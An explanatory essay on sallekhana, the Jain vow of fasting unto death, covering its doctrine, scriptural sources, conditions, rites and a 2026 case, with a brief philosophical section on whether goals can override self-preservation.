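# Sallekhana, the Jain fast unto death, and goals that override self-preservation

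## What is sallekhana, and what question does it raise about survival?

Sallekhana is a Jain vow to thin out the passions and the body by fasting gradually until death. A Jain may take it when the body can no longer support a religious life. The practice is old, and hundreds of inscriptions across India commemorate men and women who died this way, according to *The Jain Tradition* in the University of Utah's Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive. Some Jains still take the vow in extreme old age or terminal illness.

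One of them was Muni Shrutasagara ("muni" is a title for a monk), who accepted the vow on 4 June 2026 at Kasabe Digraj, in the western Indian state of Maharashtra, and died there on 13 June, aged 80. According to an obituary in the Mumbai newspaper Free Press Journal (2026), he was previously named Subhashchandra Jain and came from a Jain family in Madhya Pradesh. He took a degree in mechanical engineering and in 1968 founded a firm that became one of the state's leading makers of farm equipment. He married and had two children. After his wife died in 2012 he gave more and more of his time to religion, first under the vows of an advanced householder and then, from May 2019, as a monk. According to the obituary, he took the final vow after recognising that his health was declining.

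An earlier article in the same paper, the Free Press Journal, names him as Anil Jain, perhaps because his firm was Anil Industries, and dates the start of the fast to 4 June in one place and 5 June in another. The later account is fuller and internally consistent, so it is the better guide, but the earlier one is still useful for the setting. It reports that a committee organised a public festival around the fast, and that the organisers asked the thousands of devotees who came to keep silent so as not to disturb the monk's meditation. The obituary relies on unnamed eyewitnesses for its description of a peaceful death, and neither article quotes a doctor. Both mention that India's Supreme Court has yet to decide whether the law should treat such a death as suicide.

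The word "sallekhana" means a thinning or scouring out. Jain writers distinguish an inner thinning, of the passions, from an outer thinning, of the body, and the vow covers both. The English phrase "fast unto death", which newspapers favour, describes the outcome accurately but omits the inner thinning. Jains of the Svetambara branch call the vow santhara, according to *मृत्यु के महोत्सव की तैयारी* ("Preparing for the festival of death"), an article in the Hindi newspaper Patrika. Indian court papers and the English-language press often use that word too. Samadhi-marana, roughly "death in composure", is the kind of death the vow aims at. The obituary of Shrutasagara uses the term "yama sallekhana", where "yama" marks the final and irrevocable form. A Jain can also take a "niyama" vow, which runs for a fixed term of years, as the monk in the Patrika article did while he was still a businessman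 in Jaipur.

### The Jain ideas behind the vow

Jains believe that every living thing has a soul (jiva), a conscious and eternal substance that passes from body to body. There are infinitely many separate souls, and each expands or contracts to fit the body it occupies, from a microscopic organism to a blue whale, according to *Jain Beliefs* in Jainpedia, an online encyclopedia of the religion. Left to itself, a soul would be pure consciousness, all-knowing and blissful, but karma prevents this.

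Jains think of karma as a very fine kind of matter that fills the universe and sticks to the soul, whereas Hindus and Buddhists usually mean the moral consequences of what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023) describes the passions as the glue. When someone acts out of anger, pride, deceit or greed, the particles stick and cloud what the soul can know. The entry compares this to looking into a red mirror, which makes a person's face appear red. The Sanskrit word for the colour (*raga*) also means attachment. Medieval Jain thinkers calculated how much karmic matter a given act brings in and how long it stays. They sorted karma into eight main classes and 148 kinds, and one of these classes determines how long a creature lives.

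Karma also drives rebirth. When a body dies, its soul takes another, and its karma determines whether the next life will be that of a human, a god, an animal or plant, or a being in hell. Liberation (moksha) ends this cycle. To reach it, a person has to stop new karma from flowing in and wear away existing karma, which Jains do through self-restraint and austerities such as fasting. Once no karma remains, the soul takes no new body after its last death. It rises to the top of the universe and stays there in permanent bliss, still an individual. Liberation normally takes a vast number of lifetimes, with setbacks on the way, and Jains hold that only humans can complete it. Even the gods, whose lives are more pleasant, must first be reborn as humans.

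On Jainpedia's account, liberation comes only to a soul that has already shed its karma and become omniscient. For nearly everyone who takes the vow of sallekhana, then, the hope must be for less karma and a better next birth, with liberation some way off. The article *Sallekhana* explains that Jains often think of the fast as the ultimate goal of life, because liberation requires all action to cease and the fast frees the soul from body and mind. Taken at face value, this overstates what the fast achieves, since every death separates a soul from its body.

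These beliefs lead to the rule of non-violence (ahimsa), which forbids injuring any living being in deed, word or thought. It is the first of the five great vows, and the others are to speak the truth, not to steal, to be celibate and to own nothing. Because Jains believe that souls inhabit plants, water and even soil, the rule reaches much further than most moral codes. Walking, drinking and breathing can all do harm, and accidental injury counts, though Jains came to judge deliberate injury as much worse. The rule also makes eating a moral matter. *6 facts about Jains in India* (Starr, 2021) reports that 92% of the Jains surveyed by the Pew Research Center were vegetarians and that 67% also avoided root vegetables, because pulling up a root destroys the whole plant. Pew interviewed only 109 Jains for that survey, so these percentages are approximate.

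In Jain ethics, staying alive therefore involves harming other beings. The *Acaranga Sutra*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to around the fourth or third century BCE, lists motives that lead a monk to injure the beings of the earth, and survival comes first. The order may not mean much, though. The list continues through praise and honour to liberation itself, so the warning seems to be against violence for any reason, however good it looks.

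Only monks and nuns take the great vows in full. Lay Jains can take "lesser vows", which apply the same principles within the limits of a life with a family and a trade. For instance, a layperson is faithful to a spouse, where a monk is celibate. Jainpedia describes the gap between lay and monastic life as so wide that Jains have eleven stages (*pratima*) by which a layperson can approach monastic life, stopping at any stage. Shrutasagara reached the seventh before his initiation. Besides property and family, monks and nuns renounce the care people ordinarily take of their own bodies, down to the wish for warmth and comfort and the instinct to escape pain. Laypeople can also undertake the fast. Amar Ujala's *देवास* (2026), another Hindi newspaper report, describes how Anmol Mati, an 83-year-old woman from Khategaon in Madhya Pradesh, died under the vow. She had reached the tenth stage and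 was apparently still a laywoman.

Jainism has two main branches, Digambara ("sky-clad"), whose fully initiated monks wear no clothes, and Svetambara ("white-clad"), whose monks and nuns wear white robes. Shrutasagara belonged to the Digambara branch. Svetambaras believe that women can attain liberation, but Digambaras disagree because they believe women cannot achieve total detachment. Both branches share the account of soul and karma given above and accept the authority of the *Tattvartha Sutra*, an early Sanskrit summary of doctrine. Members of both have died under the vow of sallekhana.

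India's 2011 census counted 4.45 million Jains, 0.37% of the population, according to Jain Avenue's *Jain Population in India*, which also mentions a dispute over whether the census misses some of them. They are the smallest of the country's six major religious groups. Most live in the west, especially in Maharashtra, and they make up 4% of Mumbai's population. They are also much better educated than Indians overall. Starr cites the census figure that 34% of Jain adults have at least a college degree, compared with 9% of all Indian adults. It is therefore less surprising than an outsider might suppose that an engineer who ran a factory took this vow.

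### Goals, means and staying alive

Sallekhana is interesting outside the study of religion because it seems to imply something about goals in general. We need three terms to explain what it implies.

A final goal is something that an agent (a person, or anything else that acts on goals) wants for its own sake. For a woman who sings in a choir because she loves singing, singing is a final goal. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. The singer wants a bus ticket on Tuesdays because the choir rehearses across town, and she would stop wanting one if the choir moved next door. Self-preservation is acting to continue existing, as the singer does when she looks both ways before crossing the road.

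A woman who looks both ways before crossing a road may want to stay alive as a means to other goals, such as going to a concert in the spring or raising her young children. Or she may want to stay alive as an end, in which case she would still want it if the concert were over, her children had grown up and she had no other projects left. Most people probably want it in both ways, and they also have a reflex that makes them jump back from a car before they think of any goal. In ordinary circumstances, she looks both ways whatever her reason.

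If someone wants to live purely as a means to something else, her wish should lapse when living no longer serves that purpose, just as the wish for the bus ticket does. She then loses nothing she still values by dying. Someone who wants to live as an end may still choose to die for something she values more, as a parent might for a child, but unlike the first person, she gives up something she wanted for itself. We can't tell which of these has happened just from seeing someone accept death.

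A Jain has a strong reason to want a human life as a means to liberation. Human birth is rare, and only humans can reach liberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists twelve contemplations that aid detachment, and one is the thought that one must attain enlightenment before death. But wanting to live as an end is a problem within the tradition, because attachment to worldly things binds karma to the soul. A Jain monk therefore has reason to separate these two wants, which coexist harmlessly in the singer.

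Sallekhana also raises the question of what survives. If souls are eternal, a Jain who fasts to death does not expect to stop existing, and self-preservation in the strictest sense is guaranteed whatever anyone does. *Selfhood, persistence, and immortality in Jaina philosophy* (Bajželj, 2024) examines which aspects of a living being persist beyond death and in what sense liberation is an immortal condition. By his own beliefs, Shrutasagara left a body behind, though an observer who doesn't share those beliefs would say that a man died. Claims about the usefulness of survival normally concern the agent that acts in the world, including its body, and in that sense he did not preserve himself.

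Many philosophers expect survival to be useful for almost any final goal, since an agent that no longer exists can do nothing further to achieve its goal. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means. The sallekhana vow looks like a goal that a person completes by dying. Is it a counterexample to the claim, or does the claim, properly stated, already allow for it?

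## Why does Jain doctrine approve of a fast that ends in death?

Jain doctrine's approval of the fast depends on what a Jain hopes to gain from it and on what purpose the body served until then. Jain teachers have written a good deal about both, partly because a vow that ends in death seems to conflict with the religion's first rule, which is to injure no living being. By the sixth century CE, the Digambara monk Pujyapada was already answering that objection in the *Sarvarthasiddhi*, his commentary on the *Tattvartha Sutra*.

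### From passion to fasting

The reasoning starts with the passions, which make karma stick to the soul. According to *Shravakachar of Vasunandini*, an English edition of a Digambara manual for laypeople, the *Tattvartha Sutra* states that karma flows in and binds the soul for a long time when someone acts from passion, but the inflow lasts only an instant when the person is free of passion. Two people can therefore do the same thing, such as walking across a field, with very different results for their souls.

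Restraint keeps new karma out, and austerity (*tapas*) wears away the old. Colette Caillat's *Fasting Unto Death According to the Jaina Tradition*, a study based mainly on the oldest Svetambara scriptures, lists the six outer and six inner austerities that Jains recognize. Most of the outer ones concern food, and the first is to go without meals. The inner ones include confession, study, meditation and service to the community. Jains can vow an austerity for a time or for good. The fast unto death is the first outer austerity vowed for good, so it belongs to the same family as the short fasts that Jains keep while they are well.

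Fasting also spares the creatures that a person destroys, deliberately or accidentally, by eating and walking about. For this reason, the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive describes sallekhana as the fullest expression of non-violence. In the *Acaranga Sutra*, a monk preparing for his last fast checks the ground for eggs, seeds, ants and drops of water. If animals bite him while he lies there, he must not kill them.

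The harm done by eating may explain why Jains chose fasting as the form of a good death, but it doesn't explain why they approve of a death at all. A person who neither eats nor moves about harms almost nothing, so thinning the body seems to serve non-violence. But if the harm done by eating were reason enough to stop, a healthy monk of twenty should stop today, and Jain teachers forbid that.

Pujyapada relies on a definition of injury (*himsa*), which Vijay K. Jain (2018), in *Tattvartha Sutra (with commentary)*, translates as the severing of a being's vital powers through activity "tinged with passionate disposition". Pujyapada also quotes a saying of the Jina (one of the religion's enlightened teachers) that the absence of attachment and similar faults is itself non-injury. By this definition, a person who ends a life, including his own, without attachment, aversion or delusion has injured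 no one.

In their modern commentary in *Tattvartha Sutra*, Sanghavi and Dixit accept that sallekhana destroys life but deny that this is violence, because the destruction does not arise from attachment, aversion or infatuation. They add that the vow grows out of long practice in being free of passion. The argument that sallekhana is therefore not suicide is separate and has its own critics.

The two arguments for calling the fast non-violent conflict. The first is that eating kills creatures, whatever the person eating feels. The second is that violence depends on what a person feels, which implies that a monk who ate his one meal without greed would do no violence either, and so would not become less violent by giving it up. A Jain could reply that hardly anyone eats without some attachment to food or to life, so in practice fasting reduces both kinds of harm. That seems a fair reply, though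 it makes the case for fasting depend on this human weakness.

### Why the passions come first

Pujyapada describes an outer thinning of the body, in which a person gradually gives up food, and an inner thinning of the passions, in which the person gradually gives up the occasions for anger, pride, deceit and greed, such as property, quarrels and family business.

Thinning the passions takes priority over thinning the body because karma follows passion. A person who starved while nursing a grievance would bind his soul more tightly. *Ethical Doctrines in Jainism*, a modern study, draws on the thirteenth-century lay manual of Asadhara to argue that bodily hardship has to lead to a denial of the passions. On this account, giving up the body is easier than keeping one's self-control and fixing one's mind on the self while the vital forces are leaving. In *Purushartha Siddhupaya* (translated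 by Jain, 2012), the medieval Digambara teacher Amritchandra reasons that sallekhana leads to non-violence because it subdues the passions, which cause injury, and he doesn't mention the plants and insects that the fast spares.

The word "sallekhana" originally referred to a long preparation for death. Luitgard Soni's *Jaina Modes of Dying in Ārādhanā Texts* (2014) studies the *Bhagavati-Aradhana*, a Digambara work of over two thousand verses on dying well that may date from around the first century CE. Its author, Sivarya, treats sallekhana as a stage in the preparation for a good death, not as one of the seventeen types of death he lists. He gives it one of his forty chapters on the most public form of the rite.

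This emphasis on preparation raises a problem, because Sivarya also holds that the last hour decides everything. Someone who has behaved faultlessly for years but fails at death faces endless rebirth, while some people with wrong beliefs have reached perfection in an instant by dying well. Sivarya himself asks why anyone should then bother with a lifetime of discipline, and replies that it makes the last hour easier. A monk trains his senses so that he can keep meditating while he dies, just as a prince trains with weapons every day so that his body will cope in battle.

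A story in a tenth-century collection illustrates why nobody should count on dying perfectly without practice. A poor blind man out begging walks into a tree, and as he falls he regains his sight and sees a pot of jewels. His blind neighbours hear of it, rush out to do the same, and come to miserable ends. The man owed his luck to merit he already had. Soni explains that he represents the rare person who dies perfectly without having practised.

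Amritchandra applies the same thought to laypeople. In *Purusharthsiddhyupay English*, another translation of his manual, he advises the householder to keep in mind the resolve to observe sallekhana properly when death approaches. Someone who does so is already practising the vow. The translator's commentary adds the practical reason that people forget many of their earlier resolves at the last moment.

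### The merchant and his storehouse

Jain teachers hold that the body feeds the passions and cannot live without injuring others, and some of their language about it is harsh, but their rules for treating it are mostly protective. Asadhara's manual states these rules most clearly. As translated by Vijay K. Jain in *Ratnakarandaka Shravakachar*, it forbids a wise man to injure a body that is steady in *dharma*, meaning here the religious life. He should maintain a healthy body with suitable food and activity, and treat an ill one with medicine. He should let it go, as one would dismiss a rogue, only if it no longer serves the religious life despite this care, or if the disease is beyond treatment.

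Samantabhadra's *Ratnakaranda Sravakacara*, the older manual that Vijay K. Jain's book translates, similarly defines sallekhana as giving up the body for the sake of *dharma* in the face of calamity, famine, old age or disease "from which there is no escape". The twentieth-century writer Champat Rai Jain, whom Vijay K. Jain quotes, also requires that the body can no longer serve as an instrument of *dharma* and that death is certain.

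In the much earlier *Acaranga Sutra*, a monk who falls sick during his austerities starts eating again. Another verse advises the wise man to learn whatever means he knows for "calming" his own life, to gain time. The traditional commentator takes this to mean that a monk made ill by too severe a penance should preserve his life so that he can continue the penance later.

Pujyapada compares a householder to a merchant who doesn't want his storehouse destroyed. If something threatens it, the merchant does his best to protect it, and if he can't save the building, he tries to save the goods. The householder has been collecting vows and virtues, and his body is where he keeps them. He doesn't want it to perish, and when it is in danger he tries to protect it by any means that does not break his vows. If he can't save the body that way, he tries at least to save the vows. S. A. Jain's older translation,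 which the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive reprints, agrees with Vijay K. Jain's on every step of the comparison.

The comparison shows well what Jains value and in what order. The merchant wants a storehouse only as a place to keep his stock, but he would be foolish to neglect it. A Jain who thinks of the body this way has a reason to stay alive only up to a definite point. But the comparison is inexact in two ways.

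The comparison to a merchant saving his goods from a burning building assumes that a person's virtues survive death. Asadhara writes of carrying the wealth of *dharma* earned in this life into the next, and warns that without the final renunciation all of it goes to waste. This argument works for a Jain, but it won't persuade an outsider who rejects rebirth and thinks the virtues perish with the person who had them.

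Second, some of the exemplary figures in the scriptures seem to have helped to bring down the storehouse, their own body. Caillat retells the story of Khandaga, a brahmin converted by Mahavira, the last of the religion's twenty-four great teachers. Khandaga took up harder and harder austerities until he was skin and bone. One night he reflected that he still had some energy and that his teacher was still there to guide him, and he decided to take the final vow while he had both. Ananda, a wealthy layman whose story the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive reprints, reasoned in much the same way after years of ascetic practice. Their own discipline had worn both men out, and neither faced a famine or an incurable disease.

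Caillat finds that older and later texts justify the fast differently. In the *Acaranga Sutra*, the monk earns the right to fast to death through long training, then tires of carrying a body that once helped him towards liberation and now hinders him. The later Svetambara texts on dying mainly consider outward circumstances, such as old age, illness and hardship. The merchant comparison fits these later texts much better than the *Acaranga Sutra*. But even the older texts, according to Caillat, recommend austerity only as far as the monk can bear it and it visibly brings him closer to the goal.

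### Wanting neither life nor death

A person can keep the vow outwardly and still spoil it by wanting the wrong things. The *Tattvartha Sutra* has a list of five faults, called transgressions (*atichara*), and Jain (2018), in *Tattvartha Sutra*, translates it together with short explanations:

1. Desire for life, which means longing to live longer.
2. Desire for death, which means longing for death to come quickly.
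3. Attachment to friends, such as recalling the games one used to play with them.
4. Attachment to pleasures, such as recalling those one has enjoyed.
5. Longing for future enjoyment, which means constantly thinking about pleasures still to come.

The commentators made the list of faults more exacting. Dayanand Bhargav notes in *Jaina Ethics* that Pujyapada takes the first fault to be reluctance to leave this body, while Asadhara sees it in a dying man's wish to hear those around him praise him. Asadhara must have been thinking of real deathbeds. A respected person who fasts to death in public attracts admirers, and may come to want to live longer to enjoy their admiration.

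The lists of transgressions also vary. Samantabhadra replaces the memory of past pleasures with fear. The *Upasakadasanga*, the Svetambara scripture that tells Ananda's story, lists longing for this world, the next world, life, death and sensual pleasures. According to ISJS's *Jainism Study Notes*, Svetambaras do not recognise attachment to friends as a transgression. This fits the *Upasakadasanga* but is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of the *Tattvartha Sutra*, which lists it. In both scriptures, the dying person must not long for life or for death.

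An old rule in the *Acaranga Sutra* is that the monk "should not long for life, nor wish for death". He must still choose the fast, since Pujyapada insists that nobody can impose sallekhana on an unwilling person. Pujyapada infers this from the verb in the *Tattvartha Sutra*, which implies that the householder takes up the practice with contentment. The monk also still has an aim. The next verse of the *Acaranga Sutra* describes a monk who is indifferent and yet wishes for the destruction of his karma. So he wants to be free of karma, accepts that he will die in the process, and has no preference about when.

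One may doubt that a person can knowingly follow a course that ends in death without wanting to die. The merchant's case suggests that it is possible, since he can leave the burning storehouse with his goods, knowing it will collapse, without wishing for the collapse. One test is what he would do if the fire went out. He would be disappointed if he had wanted to be rid of the building, but would carry his goods back in if he had only wanted to save them. The sick monk who takes food again is like the merchant who carries his goods back. But in its final form, the vow that Shrutasagara took is irrevocable, so this test works only until a person has taken it. After that, no one else can know the person's state of mind, and he may not know it himself.

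Translators have struggled with the same point. The verse that introduces the vow is three words long in Sanskrit, and S. A. Jain translates it as "The householder courts voluntary death at the end of his life." Vijay K. Jain's 2011 translation, which he quotes in his edition of Samantabhadra, had the same sentence. By 2018 he had changed it to say that the householder adopts, "with a sense of contentment", the practice of dispassionately abandoning his body. The later version is better because someone who courts death comes close to committing the second transgression, and in the Sanskrit, the householder gladly takes up sallekhana.

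The ban on longing for future enjoyment creates another difficulty. Jains believe that the vow brings a better rebirth, yet a person who takes it in order to be reborn in a heaven commits a fault. Soni quotes a comparison from the *Bhagavati-Aradhana* in which a monk who wants a reward for his penance is like someone who sells a precious gem for a cowrie shell. The reward he wants is real but far too small. Wanting liberation is not a fault, since the teacher at the bedside is supposed to arouse that wish. Sanghavi and Dixit similarly distinguish sallekhana from other Indian customs of religious death, writing that its aim is to purify oneself, with no thought of surrendering to someone else or pleasing them.

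In the older translation, *Purushartha-Siddhyupaya*, Amritchandra compares final liberation to a bride who chooses as her husband the man who steadily keeps his vows. The translator explains that the verse refers to an ancient custom in which eligible men gathered and the woman put a garland around the neck of the one she preferred.

### What the fast is believed to achieve

According to texts from both branches, most people can expect something short of liberation. In the *Bhagavati-Aradhana*, as Soni reports, the result depends on who is dying. An omniscient being goes straight to liberation. A monk who dies well has seven existences left, and a faithful layperson has many but will be reborn in a heaven. These ranks match the kinds of death Sivarya describes, from the death of people with wrong beliefs at the bottom to the death of the omniscient at the top. HereNow4U's *Saṃlekhanā (Peaceful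 Death) in Jainism is Not a Suicide* says that Kundakunda, another early Digambara teacher, used a simpler ranking of three deaths, from lowest to highest: that of someone who has right faith but lacks self-control, that of a partly disciplined householder, and that of an ascetic with pure knowledge.

In the Svetambara stories of Khandaga and Ananda, both men go to a heaven after death. Mahavira foretells that each will be born once more as a human, in Mahavideha, a distant continent in Jain cosmology, and will attain liberation there. Monks fare better in the later Svetambara texts. Caillat reports that a monk who follows the path they describe can attain liberation at once or after his third rebirth, or his seventh in some passages, while a layperson goes to a heaven. According to these texts, a good death also dispels in a moment the effects of bad deeds accumulated over ages.

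Caillat sees no fundamental difference between the Svetambara and Digambara doctrines, and the seven rebirths mentioned above, which occur in both, support her view. The doctrine differs more between periods. In the *Acaranga Sutra*, the good death completes a long and severe ascetic life. In the later texts she finds more emphasis on the final ceremony, as though the rite could to some extent make up for training that the dying person never had. This shift made the vow more accessible to laypeople, but it also made the doctrine harder to reconcile with the idea that karma wears away through long effort. Sivarya's insistence that instant perfection is not the general rule looks like an attempt to reduce this conflict.

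The branches disagree about whether women can reach liberation, which Digambaras deny. Soni finds that the *Bhagavati-Aradhana* allows women to take the vow naked, as men do, as an outward sign of total renunciation. She thinks this suggests that women could be liberated. If she is right, an early text close to the Digambara tradition was more open on the question than the branch later became.

### When keeping a vow costs a life

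In the cases so far, the person's body was already failing before they gave it up. A small group of texts also considers monks who are healthy but whose vows are in danger.

The mildest case, in the *Acaranga Sutra*, is a monk who has resolved to accept help in sickness only if fellow monks offer it unasked, or not to eat what others bring him. He does nothing to end his life, but he must keep his resolve even if he dies for lack of help.

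Another passage in the same text concerns a monk who cannot bear "the influence of cold". The commentators read "cold" as seduction by a woman and judge it better for him to die than to break his vow of chastity. Hermann Jacobi, who translated the text in 1884, notes that such a death only puts off the last struggle for liberation. According to the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, monks and nuns could also choose death to spare their community disgrace and still hope for a good rebirth.

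Soni examines four stories that Jains told to illustrate a similar permission in the *Bhagavati-Aradhana*. In two of them, a man leaves his wife to become a monk, and her family repeatedly tracks him down and brings him back to married life, which breaks his vow. When this is about to happen again, he chooses to die. In the third, an assassin posing as a Jain murders a king in front of a Jain teacher, who expects the public to blame the whole community and dies to protect it. In the fourth, a rival falsely accuses a monk of misconduct in the palace, and the king orders the monk's death, but the monk ends his own life before the king's men arrive. In all four stories the man dies quickly and alone, without the long preparation of a fast, and is reborn in a heaven.

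The stories are legends, so they show what Jain teachers were willing to condone but give little evidence of how often it happened. They also differ in what they show about doctrine. The first two show a man ranking his vows above his life, while the third is about danger to others. In the fourth, Soni notes, the commentators never explain why the monk preferred to act himself. She suggests that he may have feared that violence would disturb his composure, wanted to spare others the guilt of killing him, or wanted to prove his innocence.

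Soni also cites a passage in another Svetambara scripture, the *Sthananga Sutra*, where Mahavira permits two kinds of death besides the fast in certain circumstances, while the rest remain forbidden. According to Soni, Jain teachers neither disapproved of these exceptions nor recommended them, and accepted them only when a person was likely to find it impossible to stay on the right path. Caillat's older view that the fast is the only form of voluntary death Jains expressly allow is therefore not strictly correct, though it is true of the ideal and of almost all the practice that inscriptions record.

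These texts rank three outcomes for a monk. The best is to live and keep his vows, since a human life is where he makes progress. The next best is to die with his vows intact, even by a death that delays liberation. The worst is to live on after breaking them. This ranking explains how the same tradition can order a sick monk to eat and tell another that death is better than the life available to him. However, everyone in these stories is a monk, and the permissions that the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive describes are for mendicants only. Pujyapada advises the householder to protect his body for as long as he can without breaking his vows, and to give it up only when it is already lost.

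## Who may take the vow, and what does it ask of them?

Monks, nuns and laypeople may all take the vow, but only when the body is failing and a teacher agrees. The usual statement of the conditions is Samantabhadra's verse in the *Ratnakaranda Sravakacara*, which names calamity, famine, old age and disease. Translators differ on how strict the verse is. Jain's translation applies the phrase "from which there is no escape" to all four conditions. The former judge T. K. Tukol, in *Sallekhana is Not Suicide*, writes of an unavoidable calamity, a severe drought and an incurable disease, but does not qualify old age. On Tukol's reading, a person could take the vow simply for being old. But in both translations the person gives up the body for the sake of religion, so an old person who can still keep their vows seems to have no ground for the fast.

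Famine probably belongs on the list because Jain monks and nuns live on alms and may accept only certain kinds. In the *Acaranga Sutra*, a monk must refuse food prepared specially for him by a householder, so when food is scarce he may have to choose between eating and keeping the rule. According to the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, monastics could also take the vow if they went blind or could no longer walk and collect alms. A blind monk cannot avoid treading on insects. The Digambara teacher Shantisagara, who fasted to death in 1955, took the vow when his eyesight was weak and he could not walk without help. HereNow4U reports a similar list from the commentator Akalanka: old age, disease, failing senses, and loss of strength and of the six essential duties, presumably meaning that the person can no longer perform them.

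Under a rule in the *Tattvartha Sutra*, the householder practises sallekhana at the end of his life, which Pujyapada takes to mean at the approach of death. In the chapter *What is Sallekhanā?*, Tukol cites the case of Samantabhadra and writes that Jain teachers clearly forbid anyone to take the vow without first judging that death is very near.

Samantabhadra had a disease called *bhasmaroga*, which Tukol describes as incurable, and could no longer live by a monk's rules. He seems to have qualified for the vow under his own verse. But when he asked his teacher for permission, the teacher refused, because he foresaw that Samantabhadra had many years to live and would do important work for Jain philosophy. According to Jain, the teacher told him to put aside the marks and restrictions of a monk's life until the disease was cured.

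This is a legend about a famous author, and an ordinary teacher can't foresee how long a sick man will live. Still, the teacher's reasoning differs from that in the *Bhagavati-Aradhana* stories, where monks died rather than break their vows. He solved much the same problem by releasing a monk from his vows so that he could live. The teacher also counted the work Samantabhadra would do as a reason for him to stay alive, and the four conditions don't include what a person could still do for others.

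### Who has to agree

Tukol explains that a Jain may take the vow only with a guru's consent. Even Khandaga, after years of training, asked Mahavira for permission. According to the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, teachers do not give permission lightly. The teacher has to judge whether the person has enough spiritual discipline to sustain the fast, and whether they are acting out of anger or despair, because Jains regard a death chosen for those motives as a "fool's death".

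The family has less say. The person tells relatives and friends of the decision and asks for their forgiveness rather than their permission.

According to Caillat, the *Candavejjhaya*, a later Svetambara text on dying, gives as one reason for involving a teacher that nobody knows beforehand how he will react when death arrives. Even a wise and steady person can slip into error against his will then. The teacher therefore stays to the end, reminding the dying person of the religion's main beliefs and of saints who died well.

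In *What is Sallekhanā?*, Tukol explains that a person undertaking the fast observes until death all five great vows, which otherwise only monks and nuns take in full. A householder in effect becomes a renouncer on his deathbed, so it makes sense that he needs a monk or nun, who already lives by these vows, to administer them.

The dress and objects around the bed fit this explanation. According to the Center for the Study of World Religions' *Surviving Images* (2025), the fasting layperson wears an ascetic's white clothes and has a monastic broom, a sign of non-violence, close by. Folded hands show the person's consent. A monk or nun administers the vow and gives supportive care. A 2005 photograph shows the nun Kiran Godre attending to Ratan Bai, a 75-year-old woman waiting for death.

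This supervision may be more recent than the fast. In the *Acaranga Sutra*, the monk begs for straw in a village and takes it alone to a secluded spot. Caillat wonders whether the experienced monks who attend Khandaga are a late addition to his story. In the later texts on dying, the teacher must be present.

### Leaving the household

A person who has permission still has affairs to settle. Ananda did this years in advance. He gave a meal for his friends and relatives, put his eldest son in charge of the household, and asked them all never again to consult him on business or cook for him. Then he moved to his community's fasting hall, where he lived for more than five years before he took the vow.

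Samantabhadra tells someone taking the vow to give up affection, enmity and possessions, then to forgive relatives and others and ask their forgiveness in kind words. He treats love and hatred alike because both are attachments. A dying man who can't stop worrying about a favourite son is in as much difficulty as one who can't stop resenting a brother.

The person then confesses to the guru the wrongs he has done, caused others to do, or approved of. A merchant who never struck anyone might still have a good deal to confess, such as violence by people he employed. According to Tukol, a person with no monk within reach may instead go over his faults alone in meditation, but he still needs the guru's consent to take the vow.

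In the later Svetambara texts that Caillat studies, the person then announces the decision in front of the teacher and renews the Jain vows. He lies down on a bed called a *samthara*, which gives the vow its Svetambara name, santhara. Taking his place there signifies that he has left the world. He gives away his belongings, including any religious equipment he no longer needs, and from then on he is outside the community, which for a monk is a second departure after leaving his family.

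The person gives up food gradually and needs quiet while doing so. Tukol cites the *Acarasara*, in which Viranandi advised monks to choose a place with a religious king and devoted people who were not poor, so that nobody would disturb the fast. The advice suggests that Jains could not always count on their neighbours' approval.

The dying person spends the remaining time in prayer. The central prayer pays homage to five classes of holy beings, from the enlightened teachers down to ordinary monks. The *Candavejjhaya* advises the dying person to concentrate on whatever words of scripture have helped him before. Jains also pray for such a death long before they are dying. In what the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive calls their "universal prayer", they ask for an end to sorrow and karma, for enlightenment, and for "death while in meditation".

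Very little of this comes from people who were fasting at the time. Jain Avenue's *Research on Santhara Amid Legal Disputation* describes a researcher's 15 months of fieldwork in Jaipur, Haryana and Mumbai in 2019 and 2020. She had hoped to listen to people under the vow, but they had vowed to withdraw from the world and were often unwilling or unable to speak, even days or weeks before death. Outsiders therefore learn what the fast means mostly from scripture, and from teachers and relatives who have reasons to remember the death as calm.

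### Three forms of the fast

The *Acaranga Sutra* describes three forms of the fast, each stricter than the one before. In *bhatta-paccakkhana*, "renunciation of food", the monk gives up food and lies on a bed of straw. In *ingini-marana* he also keeps within a small space, where he may still sit, stand and stretch. In *paovagamana* he also gives up movement as far as he can, and nobody helps him. Jain commentators explain this name as "motionless like a felled tree", a derivation that Jacobi, the text's translator, rejects.

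Caillat quotes a sentence that sums up the progression, in which the monk renounces his body, then his activity, then motion. Movement, like eating, harms small creatures and draws in karma, so by keeping still the monk takes further what he began by giving up food. Everyone who takes the vow moves less as they weaken, but in *paovagamana* the monk deliberately keeps still.

The poem that describes the three forms ends by calling any of them good, so a monk does not fail by choosing the mildest. Tukol considers the mildest form open to pious laypeople as well as ascetics. It is also the closest to present-day practice, in which a monk or nun looks after the person fasting. Even the strictest form became less solitary over time. In the legends that follow the pattern of Khandaga's, experienced monks attend a man sitting motionless.

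All three forms require long training. Jacobi notes that teachers usually permitted a religious death only to someone who had done twelve years of preparatory penance. This requirement must have prevented most laypeople from undertaking the fast until later texts relaxed it.

### Whether a person may stop

WFAE's *Fasting To The Death*, a 2015 report by the American broadcaster NPR, states that a person who has a change of heart can end the fast at any point. The report does not attribute this claim to anyone, including the Jain holy man it quotes, who had assisted some 60 others.

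Whether the vow binds a person until death depends on which form they have taken. Caillat gives the scriptural terms as *ittariya* for a temporary vow and *javajjivae* for a lifelong one. Indian newspapers seem to make the same distinction with the terms *niyama* and *yama*. Someone under a temporary vow is free when the term ends. Samantabhadra's vow is lifelong, and Khandaga also renounced food for as long as he lived.

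According to an article in *Sramana 2011 01* (2011), an issue of a journal of Jain studies, someone who is still preparing for the vow may go back to eating. The article cites the *Acaranga Sutra*'s verse about the sick monk in support. After the formal vows he may not, even if the illness goes into remission or he recovers completely, because Jain tradition does not allow anyone to rescind a vow. Jains therefore advise people not to take the final vows until it is certain that the illness will not improve.

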